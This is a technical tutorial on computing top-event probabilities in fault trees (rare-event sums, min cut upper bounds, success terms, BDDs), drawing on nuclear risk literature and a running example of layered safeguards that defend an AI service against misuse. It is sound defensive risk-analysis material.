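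The table shows how quickly the excess shrinks as all four failure probabilities are scaled down. It also includes the min cut upper bound, a second approximation that treats the cut sets as independent.

| Failure probabilities | Sum | Min cut upper bound | Exact | Excess in sum | Excess in bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the running example | 1.07 | 0.765 | 0.728 | 47% | 5% |
| Divided by 2 | 0.268 | 0.247 | 0.225 | 19% | 10% |
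| Divided by 10 | 0.01070 | 0.01067 | 0.01036 | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Divided by 100 | 0.0001070 | 0.0001070 | 0.0001067 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Dividing the failure probabilities by 100 makes each two-event cut set 10,000 times less likely and each three-event overlap a million times less likely. The overlaps therefore become 100 times smaller relative to the cut sets. If no two cut sets shared a safeguard, every overlap would contain four events and become 10,000 times smaller relative to the cut sets.

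Including only some of the later terms can make the estimate less accurate. In the running example, stopping after the pairs gives 0.660, which is too low. *Approximate Evaluation Method for the Probability of the Union of Independent Events* (2025) warns that a few terms can still produce a probability above one when the inputs are large. In the earlier case of ten cut sets that are certain to occur, the true probability is 1, but the running total goes from 10 to −35 to 85.

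### When addition is exact

A system with only one minimal cut set has no overlaps, so the sum is exact however unreliable the safeguards are. If the attacker always had to defeat refusal training, the classifier, monitoring and screening, the only cut set would be {R, C, M, S}, and its probability of 0.0684 would also be the probability of the top event. Even if each of the four failed 99% of the time, the product of 0.96 would be exact, provided that the failures were independent.

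Addition is also exact when no two cut sets can occur together. Suppose each attacker picks one of the three routes at random and never tries another. If each cut set includes the choice of route, the cut sets are mutually exclusive, and their probabilities add up to (0.38 + 0.57 + 0.12) / 3, or about 0.36. A determined attacker would be more likely to try all three routes.

### What the sum does measure

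The sum is the expected number of cut sets that occur. In the running example, it is the average number of routes open per campaign. Over 10,000 campaigns, the expected numbers are:

| Routes open | Campaigns | Open routes in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,720 | 0 |
| One | 4,544 | 4,544 |
| Two | 2,052 | 4,104 |
| Three | 684 | 2,052 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,700 |

The attacker has at least one open route in 7,280 campaigns, a probability of 0.728. There are 10,700 open routes in total, an average of 1.07 per campaign. An average, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. The average is also correct when the cut sets share safeguards, because averages add even when the quantities being averaged are related.

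Sometimes the average number of open routes is the right quantity. Suppose three groups attack the system and each knows a different route. The expected number of groups that succeed is 1.07, even if the same failures help more than one of them. The sum can also be used to estimate how many open routes a developer will have to close, or the total damage if every open route adds the same amount.

In the running example, the analyst wants to know whether one attacker obtains any harmful help. An attacker who already has dangerous instructions gains little from getting them again by another route, so the analyst needs the probability that at least one route is open. Multiplying the number of attackers by 1.07 to estimate how many succeed would give more successes than there are attackers.

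### The min cut upper bound

The standard alternative to addition is the formula that Murray and colleagues use for independent paths, with the cut set probabilities in place of the path probabilities:

P(top event) ≤ 1 − (1 − Q₁) × (1 − Q₂) × (1 − Q₃) × …

In the running example, the three routes are closed with probabilities of 0.62, 0.43 and 0.88. Their product is 0.235, so the bound is 1 − 0.235 = 0.765. Jahanian shows by expanding the product that the bound never exceeds the sum.

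Jahanian credits the proof that this is an upper bound to the reliability theorists Esary and Proschan. The proof requires independent basic events and a coherent tree, meaning one in which an extra failure can never prevent the top event. Under those conditions, learning that one route is closed never makes another less likely to be closed. For example, if the single-session route is closed, refusal training is more likely to have held, which raises the chance that the spread-out route is also closed from 0.43 to 0.45. All three routes are closed in 27.2% of campaigns, but the product gives 23.5%, so the bound is 3.7 percentage points too high.

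In *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities*, Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2026) derive the same effect for a list of any length. If an event appears in two parts of the list, its occurrence makes both parts more likely. They then occur together more often than independent parts would, so the formula subtracts too little for the overlap.

The bound helps most when cut sets are likely and share few basic events. It removes nearly 90% of the excess in the running example, but only about 1% when the failure probabilities are 100 times smaller. *Some remarks on rare-event approximation* (Collet, 1996) likewise concludes that the sum is accurate when all basic events are improbable and that the bound adds negligible accuracy. Between these extremes, both methods may be too inaccurate. Halving the failure probabilities in the running example doubles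 the bound's relative error, from 5% to 10%.

The bound is less reliable for trees that are not coherent. Russell, Atwood and colleagues (1993), in *SAPHIRE Technical Reference Manual*, warn that it can be overly conservative when a tree contains NOT gates, which require something not to happen. It can also be too low. Zvoncek and Nusbaumer (2018), in *Comparison of MCUB and MCS BDD Fault Tree Solution Algorithms*, analyse a tree in which one cut set requires a component to fail and another requires the same component to work. These cut sets can never occur together, but the formula still subtracts an overlap for them, giving 0.355 when the exact probability is 0.360.

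### Factor out safeguards that every route shares

The bound becomes tighter if the analyst first factors out any event that appears in every cut set. Jahanian multiplies the probabilities of these common events, applies the bound to what remains of each cut set, and multiplies the two results:

P(top event) ≤ Q(common) × [1 − (1 − Q̂₁) × (1 − Q̂₂) × …]

Here Q(common) is the product for the common events, and each Q̂ is the probability of a cut set without them.

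Suppose the developer in the running example doesn't offer customised models. Both remaining routes require refusal training to fail, so the analyst factors out its failure probability of 0.95. That leaves failure probabilities of 0.40 for the classifier and 0.60 for monitoring. The corrected bound is 0.95 × [1 − (1 − 0.40)(1 − 0.60)] = 0.722, which is exact because each remaining event appears only once. The ordinary bound gives 0.733, and adding the cut-set probabilities gives 0.95.

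The correction matters much more if the shared safeguard is reliable. If refusal training failed only once in 1,000 campaigns, the two cut sets would have probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.0006. Both the sum and the ordinary bound would be about 0.0010, but the exact value would be 0.00076. A reviewer who looked only at the small total would miss that it is 32% too high. The error is this large because, when refusal training does fail, the attacker has two likely ways past the rest of the system, and both are often open at once.

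With the customised model included, no safeguard appears in all three cut sets. Refusal training is missing from one and the classifier from another, so nothing can be factored out and the bound stays at 0.765.

Reviewers should ask which formula a program uses, because the names vary. PTC's *Esary Proschan*, part of the documentation for its fault tree software, describes an option that factors out common events, whereas other programs apply the ordinary formula. One of Zvoncek and Nusbaumer's test trees has five cut sets, with a sum of 0.36 and an exact probability of 0.304. They report that their program's min cut upper bound was also 0.304, but the ordinary formula gives 0.321. The program may have combined some components before applying the formula.

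### Warning signs for a reviewer

**A sum near or above 1.** PTC's *Cut Set Summation* notes that adding cut sets can produce totals above 1. Russell and colleagues report this in screening analyses, where analysts enter deliberately high failure probabilities for a first look at the system. An analyst who enters 1 for every AI safeguard without test data would be doing much the same. The sum can be misleading well before it reaches 1. If many small, independent cut sets add up to 0.1, the sum is about 5% too high. At 0.5 it is 27% too high, and at 1 it is 58% too high. Some analysts may cap the total at 1, which hides the problem, so a result of exactly 1 is a reason to ask for the uncapped figure.

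**The sum needs checking when any basic event has a probability above about 0.1.** All four failure probabilities in the running example are above 0.1. When each is divided by 10, the largest is 0.095 and the sum is 3.3% too high. Epstein and Rauzy's *Can We Trust PSA?* sets the threshold at 0.01, a sensible precaution for nuclear models with thousands of cut sets. For a handful of safeguards, 0.1 is a more practical threshold, but staying below it doesn't guarantee accuracy if the same events recur across cut sets.

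**Events that recur across cut sets.** Epstein and Rauzy give the example of a system that fails if any three of its six components fail, each with a probability of 0.1. It has 20 minimal cut sets with a probability of 0.001 each, so the sum is 0.02. The exact probability is 0.01585, so the sum is 26% too high even though it is far below 1. Independent cut sets with the same total would give an excess of only about 1%, but here every component appears in half of the cut sets. The min cut upper bound is 0.0198, which is only slightly closer to the exact value.

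Any of these signs justifies a further check. In a coherent tree with independent basic events, the exact value lies between a lower limit, which is the sum minus the pair overlaps, and an upper limit, which is the min cut upper bound. For the running example, the range is 0.660 to 0.765. For the system of six components, it is 0.0101 to 0.0198, which is too wide for many purposes. If the lower limit is negative, the probability of the most probable cut set is a better lower limit.

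### Epstein and Rauzy's criticism of nuclear practice

Epstein, a risk consultant, and Rauzy, a computer scientist, published their criticism in 2005. Nearly all the programs that analysed nuclear event trees used the same approximations, so comparing programs couldn't show whether their results were right. Epstein and Rauzy managed to calculate exact results for a large nuclear model with binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs that split a fault tree into cases by whether each event happens. They compared these with a conventional program's results and concluded that the usual approach was wrong in a significant proportion of cases.

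They blamed three approximations. The programs added cut-set probabilities or used the min cut upper bound, even where probabilities were high. To keep the list manageable, the programs also discarded cut sets below a chosen probability, which is called truncation. Finally, the programs used various shortcuts for accident sequences in which some safety systems work.

Epstein presented the comparison to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission subcommittee in October 2007. The model covered the loss of external power at a Japanese plant and contained 181 accident sequences, according to the meeting transcript (*Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and Probability Risk Assessment Subcommittee*, 2007). The conventional program overestimated 128 of them and underestimated 53, and it ranked the sequences in a different order.

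The underestimates are more surprising, because the sum can be too low only if the list of cut sets is incomplete. Epstein and Rauzy illustrate this with a program that keeps 1,000 cut sets, each with a probability of one in a billion, and discards a million that are each a hundred times less likely. Together, the discarded cut sets would add ten times as much to the sum as the ones it keeps. Epstein told the subcommittee about a real cooling-water system for which the sum was too low by about a factor of ten.

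A tree with a few AI safeguards doesn't need truncation, but leaving out a route has the same effect. If the analyst forgets that customers can retrain the model, the sum over the remaining routes may no longer be an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success.

The comparison of 181 sequences can't show how much of the error came from adding cut sets, because all three approximations affected the results. A second test in the transcript comes closer to isolating that error. Epstein left successes out of both calculations for the largest core-damage sequence at an American plant, and the sum over 462 cut sets was still nearly twice the BDD result of 4 in a million. The system of six components is better evidence because its excess comes from addition alone.

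The practical effect of these errors was less clear. John Stetkar, a subcommittee member, asked whether the sequences with the largest percentage errors were so rare that they hardly mattered, and Epstein couldn't remember. Epstein also reported that both methods gave almost the same total frequency of core damage, because the overestimates and underestimates canceled. He called this fortuitous and said that accuracy depended heavily on the individual model.

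Epstein told the subcommittee that analysts should never use the min cut upper bound with large probabilities. His rule is too strict for a coherent tree with independent events, where the bound holds at any probability. The bound can still be far from the exact value, so analysts who use it as an estimate may make the mistake that worried him.

### Are overestimates safe?

Adding cut-set probabilities can overestimate risk, but this errs on the side of caution, which is a good reason to accept the sum when the only question is whether risk is below a limit. If the sum over all cut sets is below the limit, the exact probability is too, and the analyst can stop there. If the sum is above the limit, the exact probability could still be below it, so a more accurate calculation is needed.

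Another defence is that precision matters little when the inputs are uncertain or failure is likely. George Apostolakis, who chaired the NRC subcommittee, told Epstein that nobody would care if an analyst found 3 in 100,000 when the exact result was 3.2. Bäckström and colleagues, who develop nuclear risk software, write that precision is "not extremely important" when the probability of an accident after the initiating event is 0.8 or more.

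The running example supports this defence for the min cut upper bound but not for the sum. The record for refusal training gave a failure probability of 0.58 if requests vary in difficulty and close to 1 if the attacker learns. Across that range, the exact probability of the top event rises from 0.49 to 0.76, a difference of 0.27. The bound's error is much smaller, at 0.04. It gives 0.765 instead of 0.728, and the system offers little protection against this attacker at either value. The sum is too high by 0.34, which is more than the whole range.

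The defence is weaker when a developer has to choose between improvements, because the excess is uneven. Suppose the developer in the running example can afford only one of two changes. It can stop offering customised models, which closes that route, or it can improve account monitoring so that its failure probability falls from 0.60 to 0.55. Each method gives a different reduction in the probability of harm:

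| Change | Reduction by sum | Reduction by min cut upper bound | Exact reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop offering customised models | 0.1200 | 0.0320 | 0.0060 |
| Improve account monitoring | 0.0475 | 0.0259 | 0.0285 |

Under both approximations, withdrawing the customised models appears to reduce the risk more than improving the monitoring does, but improving the monitoring actually reduces it almost five times as much. The customised model matters only to an attacker who has no other open route. If screening and the classifier have both failed, the single-session route is closed only when refusal training has worked, which happens in 5% of campaigns. Withdrawing the customised models therefore reduces the risk by only 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.006.

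The min cut upper bound leads to the wrong choice even though it is only 5% above the exact probability. A method that always overestimates risk can either overestimate or underestimate the difference between two risks. Here the bound makes withdrawing the customised models look five times as effective as it is, and better monitoring look slightly less effective than it is.

Nuclear analysts have found the same unevenness. When Zvoncek and Nusbaumer recalculated the risk at the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland with a more exact method, their estimate for earthquakes fell by 43%, while their estimate for transients, a class of operating disturbances, fell by 5.5%. They also changed how they counted successes, so not all of the reduction came from better handling of overlaps. They warn that overestimating some risks more than others makes some risk categories look unrealistically important and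 can distort recommendations. Nusbaumer had already found in *Analytical Solutions of Linked Fault Tree Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2007) that the classical approach was accurate for failures that start inside the plant but not for external events, whose probabilities are typically much higher.

Bäckström and colleagues accept this objection despite their relaxed view of precision. They write that setting the probability of an accident to 1 after a severe earthquake would be conservative but would prevent any meaningful comparison of safety measures. Similarly, an AI developer that rounds 0.728 up to 1 can still conclude that the system is unsafe, but can't use the rounded figure to decide which safeguard to improve.

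## Count the safeguards that work

Adding cut-set probabilities gives too high a total because it counts overlapping outcomes more than once. An event tree separates these outcomes into sequences, each specifying which safeguards failed and which worked. The sequences are mutually exclusive by construction, as Epstein and Rauzy note, so no campaign can follow two of them and their probabilities add up exactly.

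This works only if the analyst includes the probabilities of the safeguards that worked, and nuclear programs commonly leave them out. A pump that fails once in 1,000 demands works with a probability of 0.999, and multiplying by 0.999 makes almost no difference. When a safeguard usually fails, though, its success is the rare event. In the running example, the probability that refusal training holds but the attacker obtains harmful help from a customised model is

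0.05 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.006

Without the 0.05 for refusal training, the result is 0.12, twenty times too high. In general, leaving out the success of a safeguard with failure probability q multiplies the sequence's calculated probability by 1 / (1 − q), if that success is independent of the other events in the sequence. The factor is 1.001 for the pump and 2 for a safeguard that fails half the time.

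The success probability has to cover the whole campaign. With a break rate of 5.8% per attempt, refusal training holds through all 50 attempts only 5% of the time. An analyst who entered the per-attempt success rate of 0.942 would get 0.113 for the sequence, which is almost as wrong as leaving the term out.

### The same campaign in two sequences

An event tree for the running example can branch first on refusal training, then on the classifier, and then on screening or monitoring if the outcome still depends on it:

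| Sequence | Outcome | Successes counted | Successes left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals hold, classifier works | Safe | 0.030 | 1 |
| Refusals hold, classifier fails, screening works | Safe | 0.014 | 0.40 |
| Refusals hold, classifier fails, screening fails | Harm | 0.006 | 0.12 |
| Refusals fail, classifier works, monitoring works | Safe | 0.228 | 0.95 |
| Refusals fail, classifier works, monitoring fails | Harm | 0.342 | 0.57 |
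| Refusals fail, classifier fails | Harm | 0.380 | 0.38 |

When the successes are counted, the three harmful sequences add up to 0.728, the exact probability of harm. Without the successes, each harmful sequence is just a cut set, so the total is 1.07, the sum of the cut sets. The last row already includes the campaigns that account for 0.114 of the customised model's 0.12 and 0.228 of the 0.57.

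A reviewer can look for this error by adding up all the sequences, including the safe ones. The total should equal the probability or frequency of the initiating event, which is 1 per campaign here, but it is 3.42 when the successes are left out. *Quantification of MCS with BDD, Accuracy and Inclusion of Success* (Wang, Bäckström and Krcal, 2014) makes this comparison for a full-scale nuclear model of a loss of external power, which has a frequency of 0.204 per year. The sequences added up to 0.259 without the successes and to 0.204 with them.

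### The delete-term approximation

Programs that leave out success probabilities still use the successes to rule out impossible combinations. This method is called the delete-term approximation. For the sequence in which refusal training holds but the attacker obtains harmful help, it has four steps:

1. List the minimal cut sets for the harm: {R, C}, {R, M} and {S, C}.
2. List the minimal cut sets for the failure of whatever worked, which here is just {R}.
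3. Delete every cut set in the first list that contains a whole cut set from the second. This removes {R, C} and {R, M}, because refusal training can't both hold and fail in the same campaign.
4. Calculate the probability of what is left, {S, C}, without a term for the success. The result is 0.12.

The deletion in the third step is correct, and the error comes entirely from the fourth. *Probability subtraction method for accurate quantification of seismic multi-unit probabilistic safety assessment* (Park and Jung, 2020) measured this error in a four-event example with one success. The result was 1% too high when every event had a probability of 0.01, 11% too high at 0.1, 100% at 0.5 and 900% at 0.9. These errors match the factor of 1 / (1 − q).

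Calculating the remaining cut sets exactly doesn't help, because they no longer include the success terms. In *Issues and Approaches Regarding Success Terms for Probabilistic Risk Assessment Models* (Knudsen, Smith and Calley, 2022), a small event tree has nine basic events, each with a probability of 0.3. The delete-term total was 0.944 with both the min cut upper bound and a BDD, but the true value was 0.710.

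The approximation is the default in the PRA program SAPHIRE. In *Event Tree Success Branch Modeling Approaches in SAPHIRE/SPAR*, Ma and Schroeder (2014) explain why it usually causes little trouble. In models of faults that start inside a plant, safety systems generally fail with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 or less, and nobody needs a frequency for the sequences that end safely. Citing NRC guidance, they suggest counting successes explicitly when a system's failure probability exceeds 0.05, the level at which leaving out one success makes a sequence's frequency about 5% too high. All four safeguards in the running example have failure probabilities far above that threshold.

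### How large the error is in nuclear models

Two groups compared full-scale models with and without success probabilities. The figures below use BDDs to calculate the cut sets in both cases, so most of each difference comes from the successes:

| Model | Successes left out | Successes counted | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and Jung, loss of external power | 0.000241 | 0.000233 | 3% |
| Park and Jung, strong earthquake | 2.12 | 0.627 | 238% |
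| Knudsen and colleagues, loss of external power | 6.06 in 10 million per year | 6.00 in 10 million per year | 1% |
| Knudsen and colleagues, earthquakes | 5.23 in a million per year | 4.03 in a million per year | 30% |

Park and Jung modelled a site with three reactors and calculated the probability that at least one suffers core damage. They added up the probabilities of seven combinations of damaged and undamaged reactors, six of which include at least one surviving reactor. In the earthquake model, the result for damage to one particular reactor alone was 0.563 instead of 0.00155, about 360 times too high. That reactor has a twin of the same design, and in the model an earthquake breaks identical equipment in both, so the twin is very unlikely to survive if the first reactor fails.

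When safeguards are likely to fail, the rare-event approximation distorts some results much more than others. Knudsen and colleagues divided earthquakes into six bands of strength, and one band accounted for more than 90% of the total correction. Its estimate fell by two thirds, whereas the estimates for the two stronger bands fell by less than 2%. In the running example, counting successes divides the estimate for one harmful sequence by twenty. It doesn't change the estimate for the sequence in which refusal training and the classifier both fail, because that sequence contains no successes.

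### When the total is right but the sequences are wrong

An analyst who wants only the overall probability of harm can sometimes ignore the successes. The analyst can pool the cut sets from all the sequences, remove duplicates, and calculate the probability that at least one occurs, instead of adding up the sequences. In the running example, the pooled list is the original three cut sets, so an exact calculation again gives 0.728. When Wang and colleagues pooled the core-damage sequences in their model, the result was only 4% higher than when they counted successes.

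Pooling is exact if the tree is coherent. *Insights gained from applying negate-down during quantification for seismic probabilistic safety assessment* (Kim and Kim, 2022) describes a non-coherent tree for which pooling is not exact. Core damage occurs if A and C both fail, or if A works while B and D fail. If A fails and C works, the plant is safe even when B and D fail. The delete-term list, {A, C} and {B, D}, wrongly counts that safe outcome as core damage, so even a BDD built from the list gives an answer that is too high.

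Individual sequences matter when each is used in a further calculation. In Kim and Kim's earthquake models, for example, some sequences become the initiating events of a second event tree, so any error in their frequencies carries over into that tree. An AI developer might similarly estimate the damage for each route to harmful help.

The developer then has to decide which campaigns belong to which route. The customised model is open in 12% of campaigns and is the only open route in 0.6%. If it gives much more dangerous help than the standard model and attackers prefer it, 0.12 is the right weight for the damage done through it. The remaining harmful campaigns then have a probability of 0.728 − 0.12 = 0.608. Keeping the full 0.38 and 0.57 for the other routes as well would count some campaigns more than once.

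### Ways to include the successes

The most direct remedy is to keep the successes in the cut sets. In the approach Kim and Kim call negate-down, a program expands a system's success into successes of its basic events. If either of two component failures would disable the system, both components have to work, but if it takes both failures to disable it, one working component is enough.

Suppose the event tree asks whether the standard model as a whole stays safe, meaning that neither {R, C} nor {R, M} occurs. Either refusal training has to hold, or the classifier and monitoring both have to work. Combining this with harm through the customised model, {S, C}, gives two possibilities:

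- Screening fails, the classifier fails and refusal training holds. The probability is 0.006.
- Screening fails and monitoring works, but the classifier both fails and works. This is impossible, so the program deletes it.

Negate-down makes different sequences mutually exclusive, but cut sets within one sequence can still overlap. The analyst can make those mutually exclusive too. For example, if harm requires A to fail together with B or C, the first term can be "A and B fail" and the second "A and C fail while B works". The two terms can't occur together, so the sum of their probabilities is the exact probability of harm.

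Expanding successes makes large models much harder to solve. Kim and Kim write that analysts can't do it for a whole plant, and advise them to expand success branches that have simple logic and high failure probabilities. A tree with a few AI safeguards is small enough for the analyst to expand every branch.

A remedy that takes less computation is to calculate the success probability separately and multiply each sequence by it. This reduced the total in Knudsen and colleagues' nine-event example from 0.944 to 0.723, close to the true 0.710. The program still has to delete impossible cut sets first. If it multiplied all three cut sets in the running example by 0.05 without deleting any, they would add up to 0.0535 instead of 0.006. Ma and Schroeder warn that one of SAPHIRE's options for including success probabilities skips the deletion, and they recommend that option only where the systems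 don't share basic events that would make them fail.

Shared events also make the separate success probability too high. In the running example, the standard model stays safe in 27.8% of all campaigns, so multiplying gives 0.278 × 0.12 = 0.033, more than five times the true value. The classifier has already failed in this sequence, so the standard model stays safe only if refusal training holds, which has a probability of 0.05. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of error in their full-scale model, where this method overestimated one of the main core-damage sequences by 35%. All the sequences together still added up to the correct 0.204 because the safe ones dominate the total, so a correct total doesn't show that each harmful sequence is right.

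Subtraction avoids negated events altogether. Park and Jung calculate the probability of the failures in a sequence, then subtract the part in which the supposedly successful system fails as well:

P(failures, with the system working) = P(failures) − P(failures, with the system failing too)

For the customised model this gives 0.12 − 0.114 = 0.006. Both inputs need to be accurate, because the answer is a small difference between two larger numbers. If an approximation overstated the second by 5%, the answer would fall to 0.0003.

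Finally, a program can represent failures and successes in the same diagram. Wang and colleagues build one BDD for the failures in a sequence and another for the systems that worked, then merge them. Shared events have the same state in both parts, so the merged diagram gives the right probability for each sequence if the program uses no cut-offs or other approximations.

### When the upper bound is too low

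Including successes can push the min cut upper bound below the true value, as in Zvoncek and Nusbaumer's tree. The three harmful sequences in the running example have probabilities of 0.006, 0.38 and 0.342. Their sum is exactly right at 0.728, but the bound's formula gives

1 − (1 − 0.006) × (1 − 0.38) × (1 − 0.342) = 0.594

This is 18% too low because the formula subtracts overlaps between sequences that can never occur together. Learning that one sequence hasn't happened makes each of the others more likely, but the proof of the bound depends on the opposite.

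Some trees have to include a success even before anyone divides them into sequences. Jahanian describes a gas pipe that leaks downstream of an isolation valve. If the valve fails to close and the escaping gas ignites, there is an explosion. If the valve closes, pressure builds up behind it, and the pipe explodes if a relief valve fails. The tree is non-coherent because a failure of the isolation valve can prevent the second kind of explosion. An AI service could have a similar structure if it sent requests that the classifier blocked to an older model that was easier to jailbreak.

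With L for the leak, V for failure of the isolation valve, I for ignition and R for failure of the relief valve, the cut sets are {L, V, I} and {L, not V, R}. Each of the four events has a probability of 0.05, and Jahanian compares three ways of writing the tree:

| Cut sets | Exact | Bound with L factored out | Ordinary bound | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {L, V, I}, {L, not V, R} | 0.0025000 | 0.0024941 | 0.0024997 | 0.0025000 |
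| The same, with "not V" left out | 0.0026188 | 0.0026188 | 0.0026247 | 0.0026250 |
| The first two plus {L, R, I} | 0.0025000 | 0.0026128 | 0.0026244 | 0.0026250 |

In the first row of the table, both bounds are below the exact value, which can't happen in a coherent tree. The factored bound is normally the closer of the two, but here it is further from the exact value. Leaving out the working valve raises every result, as in the delete-term approximation. The third row adds a combination that already causes an explosion whether or not the isolation valve closes, so the exact value stays the same, but both bounds rise above it.

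The differences here are tiny because the events are fairly rare. Kim and Kim give an example with a larger error, in which a redundant pair of components, K and L, works if either one does. Expanding the pair's success doubles the number of cut sets, which raises the bound, but each added success lowers the probability of its cut set. When K and L each fail with probability 0.1, the bound is 0.0443 core-damage events per year, slightly above the exact 0.0439. At 0.2, the bound is still 0.0443, which is below the exact 0.0456.

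Applying the bound within each sequence and then adding the sequences avoids subtracting overlaps between them. In Kim and Kim's second case this gives 0.0493, which is again above the exact value. The result isn't always above the exact value, because within one sequence some cut sets can still need a component to work while others need it to fail, as in the gas-leak tree. The bound can also be well above the exact value when several cut sets share the same successes. In one sequence of Knudsen and colleagues' nine-event example, the bound is 0.193 and the exact probability is 0.146.

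## Compute the exact probability

Nuclear analysts approximate because exact calculation is slow for models with thousands of basic events. A tree with a few AI safeguards is small enough to solve exactly, and an analyst can solve the running example by hand. Several methods give the exact answer, 0.728, but the work grows faster with the size of the tree in some than in others. Analysts also tend to make different mistakes with each method, so a reviewer can use one to check another.

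### Inclusion-exclusion

The inclusion-exclusion formula gives the exact probability if the analyst keeps all its terms. For the running example, the sum of the cut sets, minus the overlaps of pairs and plus the overlap of all three, is

1.07 − 0.4104 + 0.0684 = 0.728

The number of terms in the inclusion-exclusion formula depends on the number of cut sets, which can be much larger than the number of events. The system that fails if any three of its six components fail has 20 cut sets, so the formula has 1,048,575 terms, even though the components can fail or work in only 64 combinations. Inclusion-exclusion is practical for perhaps five or six cut sets, and other methods are better beyond that.

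### Disjoint products

Another method rewrites the cut sets so that no two can occur together, which makes simple addition exact. The analyst goes down the list and removes from each cut set whatever the earlier ones already cover:

- **R and C fail.** Nothing comes before this cut set, so it keeps its full probability of 0.38.
- **R and M fail.** The cases in which C also fails are already in the total. What remains is R and M failing while C works, or 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.342.
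- **S and C fail.** The cases in which R also fails are already in the total. What remains is S and C failing while R works, or 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.006.

The three products add up to 0.728. They correspond to the three harmful sequences in the event tree, which separates the outcomes in the same way.

The order of the list changes the individual products but not the total. If the analyst starts with the customised model, the products are 0.12 for S and C, 0.266 for R and C, and 0.342 for R and M. The customised model's product rises from 0.006 to 0.12, although the system has not changed. A reviewer should therefore not accept a disjoint product as a measure of how much a route contributes to the risk.

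An unlucky order of the cut sets also creates more products. If the list runs {R, M}, {S, C}, {R, C}, the second cut set splits into one part where refusal training works and another where refusal training fails but monitoring works. The total is still 0.728, but computing it now takes four products. Such splits multiply in a long list. Yue, Larangeira and colleagues left disjoint products out of their comparison in *An Investigation and Implementation of Quantification Methods for Probabilistic Contingency Analysis* (2020) because the method suffers from much the same rapid growth in the number of terms as inclusion-exclusion.

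### List every combination

The simplest exact method is to list every combination of failures and successes, calculate the probability of each, and add up the harmful ones. Four safeguards have 16 combinations. In the table below, bold type marks the combinations in which the attacker has at least one open route:

| | M and S fail | Only M fails | Only S fails | M and S work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
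| R and C fail | **0.0684** | **0.1596** | **0.0456** | **0.1064** |
| R fails, C works | **0.1026** | **0.2394** | 0.0684 | 0.1596 |
| R works, C fails | **0.0036** | 0.0084 | **0.0024** | 0.0056 |
| R and C work | 0.0054 | 0.0126 | 0.0036 | 0.0084 |

Each entry is the product of four probabilities. For example, the probability that R and M fail while C and S work is 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.2394. The eight bold entries add up to 0.728. As a check on the arithmetic, all sixteen entries add up to 1.

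The analyst can test each combination directly against the gates of the tree. This method therefore doesn't need a list of cut sets, which avoids any mistakes in deriving one. Trees with NOT gates need no special treatment, because each combination already specifies which safeguards work.

The number of combinations doubles with each added event. Twenty events have about a million combinations, which a short script can handle in seconds, and thirty have about a billion. Yoo and Heo (2022), in *Lessons-learned of using Monte Carlo method with Important Sampling*, work through a four-event tree in the same way and note that a power plant model has more than 3,000 basic events. For 3,000 events, the number of combinations has 904 digits.

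### Build a binary decision diagram

A BDD avoids most of this work by branching on one event at a time and ending each branch as soon as the outcome is settled. For instance, if refusal training and the classifier have both failed, the attacker has an open route whether or not monitoring and screening work. One branch of the diagram therefore replaces four entries in the table.

For the running example, the analyst can ask about the safeguards in the order R, C, M, S:

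1. **Refusal training.** If it fails, the attacker needs only the classifier or monitoring to fail as well. If it works, the attacker needs both screening and the classifier to fail.
2. **The classifier, after refusal training has failed.** If the classifier also fails, the result is harm. If it works, the outcome depends on monitoring.
3. **The classifier, after refusal training has worked.** If the classifier fails, the outcome depends on screening. If it works, the result is safe.
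4. **Monitoring.** Failure means harm and success means safety.
5. **Screening.** Failure means harm and success means safety.

The diagram has one node for each of the five questions, plus two end points for "harm" and "safe". The classifier needs two nodes because its failure has different consequences on the two sides.

The analyst then works from the bottom up and calculates the probability of harm at each node:

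| Node | If it fails | If it works | Probability of harm from this node |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Harm | Safe | 0.60 |
| S | Harm | Safe | 0.30 |
| C, after R fails | Harm | Go to M | 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.76 |
| C, after R works | Go to S | Safe | 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.12 |
| R | Go to the first C | Go to the second C | 0.95 × 0.76 + 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.728 |

Every row uses the same rule. If q is the failure probability of the safeguard at a node, then

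P(node) = q × P(branch if it fails) + (1 − q) × P(branch if it works)

where P is 1 at "harm" and 0 at "safe". A safeguard can't both fail and work in the same campaign, so the two parts never overlap and adding them is exact. The factor 1 − q also includes the success probabilities that the delete-term approximation leaves out.

### Where the method comes from

The rule applies the Shannon expansion, an identity that splits any logical formula into the case where one variable is true and the case where it is false. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga, 2021) traces the diagrams to work by Lee in 1959. They became practical after 1986, when Bryant, in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, added three restrictions for use in checking the design of digital circuits. Every path must test the events in the same order,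 identical parts of the diagram must be merged, and a node must be removed if both its branches lead to the same place.

Bryant proved that, for a given order of events, each logical formula has only one such reduced diagram, and that no other diagram with that order is smaller. Reviewers can therefore compare two fault trees that look different. If both produce the same reduced diagram with the same order of events, they describe the same combinations of failures.

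Rauzy, later Epstein's co-author, introduced a BDD method for fault trees in 1993. *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2023) still described it as the state of the art for trees in which events recur, apart from improvements such as better orderings and splitting a tree into modules to solve separately.

### Read more than the total from the diagram

Each path from the top of the diagram to "harm" is a disjoint product. The running example has three, with probabilities of 0.38, 0.342 and 0.006. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) describes how to select paths to find the probability that the top event and a particular failure both occur.

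The classifier fails on the first and third paths, whose probabilities add up to 0.386, so it has failed in 0.386 / 0.728, or 53%, of harmful campaigns. Refusal training has failed in 99% of them. Monitoring takes an extra step because two of the paths don't specify whether it failed. The analyst multiplies the combined probability of those two paths by monitoring's failure probability of 0.60, then adds the full probability of the remaining path. The total is 0.5736, so monitoring has failed in 0.5736 / 0.728, or 79%, of harmful campaigns. An investigator who knows only that an attacker succeeded could use these percentages to decide which logs to examine first.

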